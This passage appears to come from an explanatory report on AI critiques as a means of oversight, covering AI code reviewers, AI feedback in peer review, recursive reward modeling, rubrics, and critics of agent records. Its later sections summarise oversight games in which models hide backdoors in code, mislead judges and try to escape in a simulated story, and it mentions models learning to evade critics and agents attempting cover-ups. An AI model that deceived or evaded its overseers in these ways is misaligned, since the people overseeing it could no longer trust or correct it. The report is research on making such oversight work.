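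The two studies had different results on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from picking the most effective critiques instead of using ordinary ones. Google DeepMind found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't train alongside the author was no better than no critic. Both could be right, because an author that only chooses among 50 solutions has little chance to discover what a fixed critic overlooks. An author that trains for many steps can learn what the critic overlooks and use it on every problem, as in the example of obvious and subtle flaws.

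Neither study went beyond one rebuttal, and both relied on AI judges. They don't show whether a second critique would help, or whether the developer should spend the money on a better judge instead.

### A test with human raters

The Google DeepMind study used an AI judge in a version of the training comparison that McAleese and colleagues considered ideal but too expensive. None of these training studies used ratings from people who had read critiques.

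To run the comparison with people, a developer would train three identical copies of a model, each with a different group of raters. One group would see only the answers, another would also see one critique of each answer, and a third would see the critique and a rebuttal. The developer would assign raters at random and give them all the same time per answer. The money saved by not producing critiques for the first group should pay for extra raters in that group. Otherwise, any apparent benefit of critiques might come from the extra spending.

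The raters would have to keep rating new answers as each model changed, because ratings of the original model's answers would measure only how well people catch the flaws it had at the start, not those it learns to produce later. For the same reason, the developer should include both a fixed critic and one that keeps training.

Experts with far more time than the raters, or tests hidden from the raters and models, would measure the quality of the answers at several points during training. Critiques would count as successful if the models trained with them gave better answers and the raters still caught a similar share of the remaining flaws late in training. If the raters' approval rose but the quality of the answers didn't, the models would have learned to evade the critic.

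## Critiques in daily use: code review and peer review

Programmers already read AI critiques as part of their work. On sites such as GitHub, a programmer proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request, which shows colleagues the lines the change adds and removes. They comment on the change and decide whether to merge it into the project. AI reviewers now comment on many pull requests too, mostly in one-turn critiques. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 300 open-source projects and found that 85% to 87% of the conversations an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment.

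### What OpenAI's reviewer can see and run

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes OpenAI's own code reviewer. It says the company trained the reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the models behind its programming tool Codex. The reviewer can run code and search the whole repository (all of the project's files), whereas CriticGPT read short programs by themselves and most earlier AI reviewers saw little more than the changed lines.

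These abilities would help with the file-access function from the first section. The reviewer could search the other files for a definition of FileAccessError. It could also run the function on /safedir_old/passwords.txt and report that the file opened, which gives the programmer a test result instead of a claim. But it couldn't know whether the project's owner wants symbolic links to work. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz says that the reviewer often doesn't know what the developer intended or have the full environment in which the code runs, so it still has to guess.

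OpenAI had experienced engineers rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 had only the changed lines, it pointed out many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it also had the repository and could run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further. OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, so we can't tell which helped more.

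Reviewers with these tools still do better when the bug is visible in the code changes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, then had AI reviewers examine the pull requests that introduced them. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines as if finding it required looking elsewhere. The reviewers also seldom ran code. Claude Opus 5, the best of them, did so in only 9.7% of its steps.

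### Why the reviewer keeps some doubts to itself

OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because developers ignore or switch off a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to favour comments with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking it takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The comment is worth posting if it is at least 37.5% likely to be right. If it would save ten hours, a 5% chance is enough. A comment on a typo that saves five minutes isn't worth posting even if it is certainly right. So a reviewer that hides everything it is unsure about would hide some of the most valuable warnings. Project owners can adjust the balance between missed bugs and false alarms by leaving instructions for the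 reviewer in the repository.

Checking can take much longer than ten minutes. Trębacz recalls several comments on her own code that she thought were wrong until an hour's work showed her that the reviewer was right. In the example above, an hour of checking would cancel out the benefit of a correct comment.

Another option is to report more problems but put the most serious first. When Yang and colleagues encouraged reviewers to explore more widely and rank what they found, detection rose by up to 5.8% at about 10% higher cost. Claude Opus 5 named the known bug in its first comment in 42% of cases and somewhere in its first five in 71.9%, so a developer who read only the top comment would have missed many real bugs. The researchers didn't count false alarms, so their results can't show how many comments a developer should read.

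OpenAI uses different checkers from the deployed reviewer when it trains models to write code. Those checkers can be oversensitive because no developer has to read their false alarms, and they can use extra information about the task. The reviewer's success is therefore little evidence about how well critiques work in training.

### What the usage figures measure

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, as well as every pull request inside it. OpenAI's programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. More than 80% of the reactions people left on comments were positive. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes, but they give no figure.

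These numbers show that many developers find the comments worth acting on, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer found, because changing a line doesn't confirm that it had a bug. An author may follow a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing with it, especially since Codex often helps to make the change. Some authors also put off fixing a real problem, which lowers the figure. And the people who react to a comment may not be typical of those who read it.

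The share of comments that lead to code changes also doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed. Suppose a set of pull requests contains 40 serious bugs. A cautious reviewer reports 10 of them and five false alarms, while a thorough one reports 30 and 30 false alarms. If developers act only on the real bugs, they act on 67% of the cautious reviewer's comments and 50% of the thorough one's, although the cautious reviewer missed three times as many bugs. OpenAI tuned its reviewer to be cautious, which should raise this rate whether or not the reviewer catches enough bugs.

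OpenAI tested recall only on bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test left out bugs the earlier reviewer missed. All of these figures come from OpenAI, which sells its AI reviewer, and nobody outside the company can check the internal figures.

The reviewer may be less useful on code that Codex wrote. It comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% on code written by people. OpenAI considers these rates similar. But in the recall test, the reviewer consistently found more of the known bugs in human-written code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing power. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may be overlooking the kinds of mistake it makes. People may also be less willing to change code they didn't write and don't fully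 understand, which would lower the 46% even if the comments were just as good.

### How outside studies compare

Outside researchers have found very different success rates, partly because they count different things. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, whose title comes from a developer's reply to an AI reviewer, examined comments in 341 public Python projects. People had marked 54.8% of Codex's 2,267 comments as resolved, close to OpenAI's internal figure, but anyone on a project can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code. (The paper says its pull requests date from 2023 or earlier, before the Codex reviewer existed, which must be a mistake.)

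Not all unresolved comments were failures. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of them and found that developers had accepted the comment in 114, replied that they had written the code that way on purpose in 112, and said that the reviewer was wrong in 67. GitHub's Copilot had a resolution rate of 72.9%, higher than Codex's, but its comments were much more often about documentation and style, which are often easier to fix. Of the Codex comments that people resolved, 89% were about code that didn't work properly.

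The best predictor of whether people resolved a comment was whether it came with replacement code. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, similarly found that across 16 AI review tools, short comments with code snippets were more likely to lead to changes. Usage rates therefore depend on how easy a comment is to act on as well as whether it is right.

Zhong and colleagues used a stricter measure, whether suggested code ended up in the project. By this measure, developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, looked at whether projects merged AI-written pull requests. Projects merged 45% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. These merge rates are weak evidence of review quality, because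 people may ignore pull requests they don't care about, and a good reviewer should stop some bad code from being merged.

The bugs collected by Yang and colleagues better show what AI reviewers miss. With up to five comments per pull request, Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only later. The second figure is encouraging because those bugs had already got past the usual checks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% and 49.0%, respectively, but it ran in GitHub's review tool rather than OpenAI's. Detection was up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines. The study is independent of OpenAI but not of the industry, since most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

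### Who still reads the code

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams could treat a review with no complaints as a guarantee of safety. In her talk, Trębacz says people have already begun to rely on the reviewer in this way. OpenAI watches for bugs that get through and hasn't found this to be a major problem so far. But the reviewer leaves no comments on 64% of the pull requests that Codex writes, so developers who work with Codex see a clean review more often than a critique.

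Of the 1,000 public bugs in the study, human reviewers had caught half and missed half. Claude Opus 5 found 719 of the 1,000, and people and Claude together found 821. A team that relied on Claude alone would therefore have missed 102 bugs that its human reviewers caught.

Developers who keep reviewing can still rely too much on the AI. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* reports a controlled experiment from 2024 in which 29 professional developers reviewed code with or without a review that appeared to come from ChatGPT. Those who had the review focused on the parts of the code it mentioned. The review did little to help them find severe problems, and they saved no time because they had to check its comments.

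The pressure to skip human review grows as AI writes more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

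| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). People commented on only about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. For many changes, one AI system now wrote the code, another critiqued it, and the human reviewer, if there was one, approved it without comment.

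The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change didn't rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on it, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere.

### A randomized study of peer review

These code review figures don't show what authors would have done without the AI's comments. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) had a control group. It tested AI feedback for reviewers at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. About an hour after someone submitted a review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could post comments on it. The system asked reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed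 to parts of the paper that might answer their questions, and objected to unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the comments, and the system never replied.

The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as controls. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of the controls. The system sent no comments on the other 3,500 or so selected reviews, mostly because they were already well written, so these two groups aren't quite comparable. Even if reviewers had revised none of those, the rate among all selected reviews would have been 22.4%, still 13 points above the controls.

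The feedback clearly caused revisions, but the number of reviewers who would have revised without it is more than a third of the number who revised with it. OpenAI's 52.7% figure has no such baseline. The company could get one by hiding a random sample of comments and counting how often authors change those lines anyway. It could then compare how many bugs turn up later where comments were hidden and where they were shown.

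The evidence that the ICLR reviews got better is weaker. Selection for feedback made reviews about 14 words longer on average, and authors' replies to them about 6% longer, but longer isn't necessarily better. Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. Thakkar and colleagues had picked those cases from reviewers who adopted more than 60% of the comments they received, while reviewers overall adopted only about 18% of all comments. The result suggests that reviewers who took most of the advice improved their reviews, but it doesn't measure the effect on reviews in general.

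Two of the paper's examples show that reviewers adopted the AI's feedback in different ways. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the submission already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer, evidently having reconsidered the question, asked about Llama 3 instead. Another reviewer had complained that a submission tested only one kind of visual task. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word, perhaps without considering them further.

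The study did not measure whether the conference accepted the right papers. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. At another conference, AAAI-26, AI wrote complete reviews to accompany the human ones. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of respondents called the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8% said an AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

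## Extending critiques to tasks people cannot check directly

Suppose an AI system proposes a study of whether a new blood test helps a hospital treat sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) sooner. The study would compare patients who had the new test with patients who had the old one. According to page 4, only the day staff know how to run the new machine. A staffing table on page 19 shows that senior doctors mostly work during the day. Patients who have the new test would therefore be more likely to see a senior doctor, and they might get treatment sooner for that reason alone. Researchers call a difference between the groups, other than the test, that affects the result a confound.

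When a critic points to both pages, the judge can check the objection in minutes, but some confounds are harder to point out. The evidence might be spread over dozens of small decisions. The objection might depend on medical knowledge, such as how sick patients tend to be when they arrive at night, and a judge without it can't tell whether the critique is right. Or a model might detect that something is wrong with the comparison but be unable to say what. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

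Leike and colleagues give other reasons why people may be unable to judge a result directly. It may be very technical, like machine code, or too complex, like a company's whole computer network. Its effects may also take a long time to appear, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.

### Critics of critics

Another AI system can help the judge by checking the critique. This is a form of recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues propose repeating in stages, with each assistant helping people evaluate the next. For the sepsis study, the first assistant might learn to answer questions such as "When do the senior doctors work?" The second might learn to criticize study designs, while people use the first to check its critiques. The third would write the proposals. People judge the work at every stage, but do a shrinking share of the checking themselves.

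This works only if each assistant has an easier task than the one it helps to evaluate, and if people divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If they check the sample size, the measurements and the ethics but not whether the groups are comparable, a confounded study can pass every check. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether a mistake by one assistant leads to larger mistakes by the next.

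Critiques may not be easier to judge than answers. In the summarization experiments by Saunders and colleagues, labelers agreed about 75% of the time both on which of two critiques was more helpful and on which of two answers was better.

### Critiques of critiques on exam questions

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* tested the idea on 32 people with bachelor's degrees, using five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some people answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others read two of these answers, wrote a critique comparing them, and gave their own answer. Others then read two critiques and the original answers, and did the same. At every level people could reject everything they had read. They had up to 20 minutes for each question.

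The table shows accuracy, with the average time the last person spent in brackets. The last two columns show the results when the researchers put about the same total effort into a majority vote instead.

| Exam | One answer | One critique | One critique of critiques | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% (18.4 min) | 58.1% (17.0 min) | 60.9% (15.8 min) | 55.8% | 60.8% |
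| Mathematics | 66.3% (14.6 min) | 82.5% (14.6 min) | 90.6% (15.5 min) | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% (17.8 min) | 78.7% (13.9 min) | 84.4% (10.3 min) | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% (16.7 min) | 75.0% (16.0 min) | 79.7% (15.0 min) | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% (16.3 min) | 84.4% (15.5 min) | 85.9% (12.6 min) | 83.6% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level, usually without the last person spending more time. But that person relied on the work of four others. On the English exam, the two answers, two critiques and final verdict took about 87 minutes in total.

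The votes are a fairer comparison. A critique of critiques beat a vote of five answers by 4.5 points on average, or about three questions out of 64. It beat a vote of three ordinary critiques by only 1.6 points, or one question. So most of the benefit came from having critiques at all, and there is only weak evidence that critiques of critiques add anything.

The researchers also tried counting the earlier verdicts without any new analysis. This did worse than a person's critique of critiques on all five exams, so people were doing more than following the majority. On the two exams where the researchers added a third level, accuracy rose again, from 60.9% to 67.2% in English and from 90.6% to 93.8% in mathematics. These scores were two or three questions better than the best vote that took the same effort.

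The researchers then moved to harder mathematics and English questions and replaced the human answers and critiques with ones from two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model critiqued its own work, and people gave the final verdicts.

| Questions and model | People unaided | With AI answers | With AI critiques too | With AI critiques of critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
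| Mathematics, large model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, small model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, large model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

On average, people's accuracy rose from 39% to 62% when they saw the AI's answers. Adding its critiques raised this to 64%, and adding its critiques of those critiques brought no further gain. People were more accurate than the AI work they were reading in 10 of the 12 comparisons. AI critiques raised their accuracy by only about half as much as human critiques had in the earlier experiment (2.3 points compared with 4.6), although the questions were different.

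Tests with AI models at every level suggest one reason. Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 98% of the time after reading two right answers, but 1% of the time after reading two wrong ones. Its critiques of critiques followed the same pattern. So if two critics overlook the staffing table in the sepsis proposal, a third that compares their critiques will probably overlook it too. These models are old, and developers have since trained models specifically to check critiques, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, but that training mainly removes false objections rather than shared omissions.

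People who check the same AI critique may also reach similar judgments. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports an experiment in which four people checked an AI critique of an ICLR submission and then rated the submission. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is only one paper, so the agreement may be a coincidence. But if the critique caused it, adding reviewers would provide much less of a check than it seems to.

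### Breaking the verdict into smaller claims

The judge could also replace the overall verdict with a rubric, a list of narrower requirements. A judge who can't tell whether the sepsis study is sound may still be able to tell whether it compares patients who arrive at the same time of day.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) used rubrics to train a model to write research plans. Another model read published papers and extracted a research goal from each, along with ten requirements that a good plan should meet. A grader received the requirements, but the model writing the plan didn't. For each requirement, the grader looked at the relevant part of the plan and listed any violations of seven general guidelines, such as "No overlooked flaws". The requirement counted as met only if the grader found none, and the share of requirements met formed part of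 the reward.

The grader was a copy of the original model, so it was no more capable than the plan writer was at the start. The researchers still expected it to give useful grades because it could see the requirements. In a study that took 225 hours of their time, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. They also approved 84% of the rubrics.

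Nobody carried out the plans, so we don't know whether they would have produced better research. Training also made the plans much longer at first, partly because a longer plan is more likely to touch on each requirement. The researchers therefore set a strict length limit, as Google DeepMind did for its critics.

The bigger limitation is that the requirements come from finished studies. A rubric drawn from a finished sepsis study might mention the staffing problem because the people who ran the study had already discovered it. A new proposal has no such study behind it, so although the guideline against overlooked flaws would still apply, the grader would have to find the confound by itself, which is the hard part of the task.

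A score that counts requirements can also be high despite a fatal flaw. A plan that meets nine of ten requirements scores 0.9 even if a confound makes its results meaningless, while a plan with a sound comparison that meets only seven scores 0.7. A developer could prevent this by giving no reward to plans without comparable groups, but would have to know in advance which requirements are essential.

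Rubrics do have an important advantage over checking only the final result, because they can also assess the reasoning. In the pilot debates by Elasky and colleagues, models often reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through bad reasoning. To test whether the models had memorized the answers, the researchers collected olympiad problems released in the previous few months, but the same thing happened.

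For example, a student might reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer is right, but the method is nonsense. If the judge only has to decide whether the answer is 1/4, a critic that objects to the method leads the judge to the wrong verdict. If the judge uses a rubric that covers each step, the same objection leads to the right verdict.

Research proposals have the same problem. If the new blood test does speed up treatment, even the confounded study would reach the right conclusion. A developer who rewarded proposals whose predictions came true would then reward this one despite its bad design.

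### Critiques of long agent records

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running code and sending messages. Suppose an agent carries out the sepsis study. Early on, it discards patients with no recorded arrival time, which seems reasonable. Much later, it finds that night staff often record the time only when a patient is seriously ill. This means the discarded patients were mostly milder night cases, and the remaining night patients are sicker on average than night patients overall. Neither step looks wrong by itself, so a useful critique would have to connect them, much as AI code reviewers have to look beyond the changed lines to find some bugs.

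*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) collected human checks of AI critiques. AI critics examined each step in the records of agents that handled customer support or wrote code to analyze data, and explained any error they found. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, then read the whole record and marked each objection as right, as pointing to a real error for a bad reason, or as a false alarm.

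About 88% of the best critic's objections pointed to a real error, but only about 65% also gave sound reasoning. So about a quarter of the objections that pointed to a real error gave a wrong or inadequate reason (23/88). That would matter more to someone who planned to train the agent on the critiques than to someone who only wanted to know where to look.

The data scientists took about 20 minutes to check a customer support record and 30 minutes to check a data analysis one. *Counsel* cites earlier work in which people took about two hours to annotate an agent's record on a software engineering test. The tasks are different, so we can't tell how much time the critiques saved.

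Pisupati and colleagues had the data scientists review only records in which a critic had reported at least one error, because checking the others would have meant doing the original, much slower task. The figures therefore measure precision but not recall, and a critic that missed most of the errors could still have scored well. Researchers will face this problem on any task where looking for errors without help is too difficult, unless they plant errors in the records.

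False alarms also add up over a long record. If a critic wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, a faultless record of 100 steps has an 87% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A person who must check every objection would then spend time on most faultless records.

The critics in *Counsel* could see only what had happened before each step, as if they were monitoring an agent while it worked. Such monitoring might let a developer stop the agent before it did any harm. But when the agent discarded the patients, a critic couldn't know what the agent would later learn about the night staff. It would have to raise the problem at the later step and refer back to the earlier one. A critic that reads the whole record afterwards has an easier task, but can't prevent the mistake.

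Elasky and colleagues also plan to test critics on records of coding agents' work, where a critic might point the judge to an undocumented edit or an attempted cover-up. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to tell whether debate, recursive reward modeling or step-by-step grading works best for deployed agents. The evidence for grading individual steps comes mostly from mathematics and code, where a program or person can often check the steps.

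### How far behind an overseer can be

All these methods depend on how capable the critic and judge are compared with the system they oversee. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by having language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop another model. They gave each model an Elo score for each role, like the ratings of chess players. The overseer's chance of winning is

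p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G is the overseer's score in the game and E_H is the score of the model trying to evade it. If the scores are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If the overseer is 400 points behind, it wins one time in eleven.

They then looked at how these scores depend on a model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In their theory, a model needs a minimum ability g₁ to play the game at all. Above that level, its score in the game rises in a straight line:

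E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁).

The slope α is how many points the model gains in the game for each extra point of general ability. Above a second level, g₂, extra ability no longer helps. In a simple counting game, for example, scores stopped rising once the models found the perfect strategy.

The slopes for the overseer and its opponent show which role benefits more as models improve. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but were no better at misleading them. This is encouraging, but on another set of questions, performance in neither role improved much with model capability.

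In another game, one model hid a backdoor (a deliberate flaw that makes the program fail on a chosen input) in a program and the other inspected the code. More capable models succeeded more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the inspector.

Engels and colleagues also considered whether a weak overseer could supervise a much stronger model by checking a slightly stronger model, which checks a stronger one, and so on. Suppose an overseer has a 600-point advantage in the game over an equally capable opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's score. Against an opponent 800 points more capable, the overseer is 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time.

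With three intermediate models spaced 200 points apart, each overseer is 400 points ahead of the model it checks and wins 91% of the time. All four checks must succeed, so the chain succeeds 68% of the time (0.91⁴). But if the game favors the opponent when both sides are equally capable, the chain does worse than a single check, because each extra check is another chance to fail.

The researchers estimated how well the best chain would do in their four games when the model at the end is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. This is a large gap: in Chatbot Arena, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The estimated success rates were:

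- 51.7% for debate
- 13.5% for Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer among them
- 10.0% for finding backdoors in code
- 9.4% for preventing an AI system from escaping in a simulated story

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge could be right 50% of the time by guessing. The researchers also never built such a chain. They calculated the rates from lines fitted to single games and assumed that success at each link is independent of the others. If models share blind spots, a flaw that gets past the first overseer may be especially likely to get past the next. The results also come from models available in early 2025, which were instructed to deceive but not trained to.

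None of the four games was a one-turn critique. To use this method on the sepsis proposal, researchers would have to measure how quickly models get better at hiding confounds and how quickly judges with critiques get better at catching them. A weak critic may still be useful if the author wants to do well. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from a weaker model raised a stronger model's score on a test of following instructions from 61.6% to 72.1%, though poor critiques helped less. An author trying to hide a confound would have no reason to use the critique this way.

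### When checking is no easier than doing

Recursive reward modeling depends on people eventually reaching an easier task by breaking up a hard one. Saunders and colleagues object that some tasks may not lead to an easier one. For example, a question about how to deal with climate change may raise difficult economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change, so breaking up the question leads back to the original problem.

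The same difficulty could arise with the sepsis study. To work out how much the staffing confound matters, the judge would need to know how much sooner senior doctors start treatment. Finding that out would take another study, which could have its own confounds. A critic of critics wouldn't help much, because nobody involved would know the answer.

Leike and colleagues support the idea that checking is often easier than doing by citing the widespread belief that P and NP are different. But solutions to NP problems can be checked quickly by definition, so the comparison doesn't show that answers to questions about climate policy or medicine can be too.

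Sometimes the critic can avoid the difficult question by asking for a better design. The hospital could train the night staff to run the machine, then decide at random which test each patient receives. Patients with the new test would then be no more likely to see a senior doctor, so nobody would need to know how much senior doctors matter. The judge only has to check that the assignment is random and that both tests are available at all hours. This won't work for every proposal, because some interventions, such as global climate policies, can't be randomly assigned.

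Saunders and colleagues also concede that their approach doesn't deal with flaws a model recognizes but can't put into words, and say that this may be a core difficulty in making AI systems safe. The discriminator-critique gap might stay large even after much work on critics. Using more critics, smaller claims or longer debates doesn't solve this, because these methods all need someone to state the flaw.

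If a model gave the sepsis proposal a low score but could not justify it, the hospital could still run a small randomized pilot before paying for the full study. If the benefit were much smaller in the pilot than in the records of past patients, that would suggest a confound, even if nobody could identify it. However, a small pilot might easily give an unclear result. The approach also works only for proposals that people can safely try on a small scale and whose effects appear soon enough to measure.
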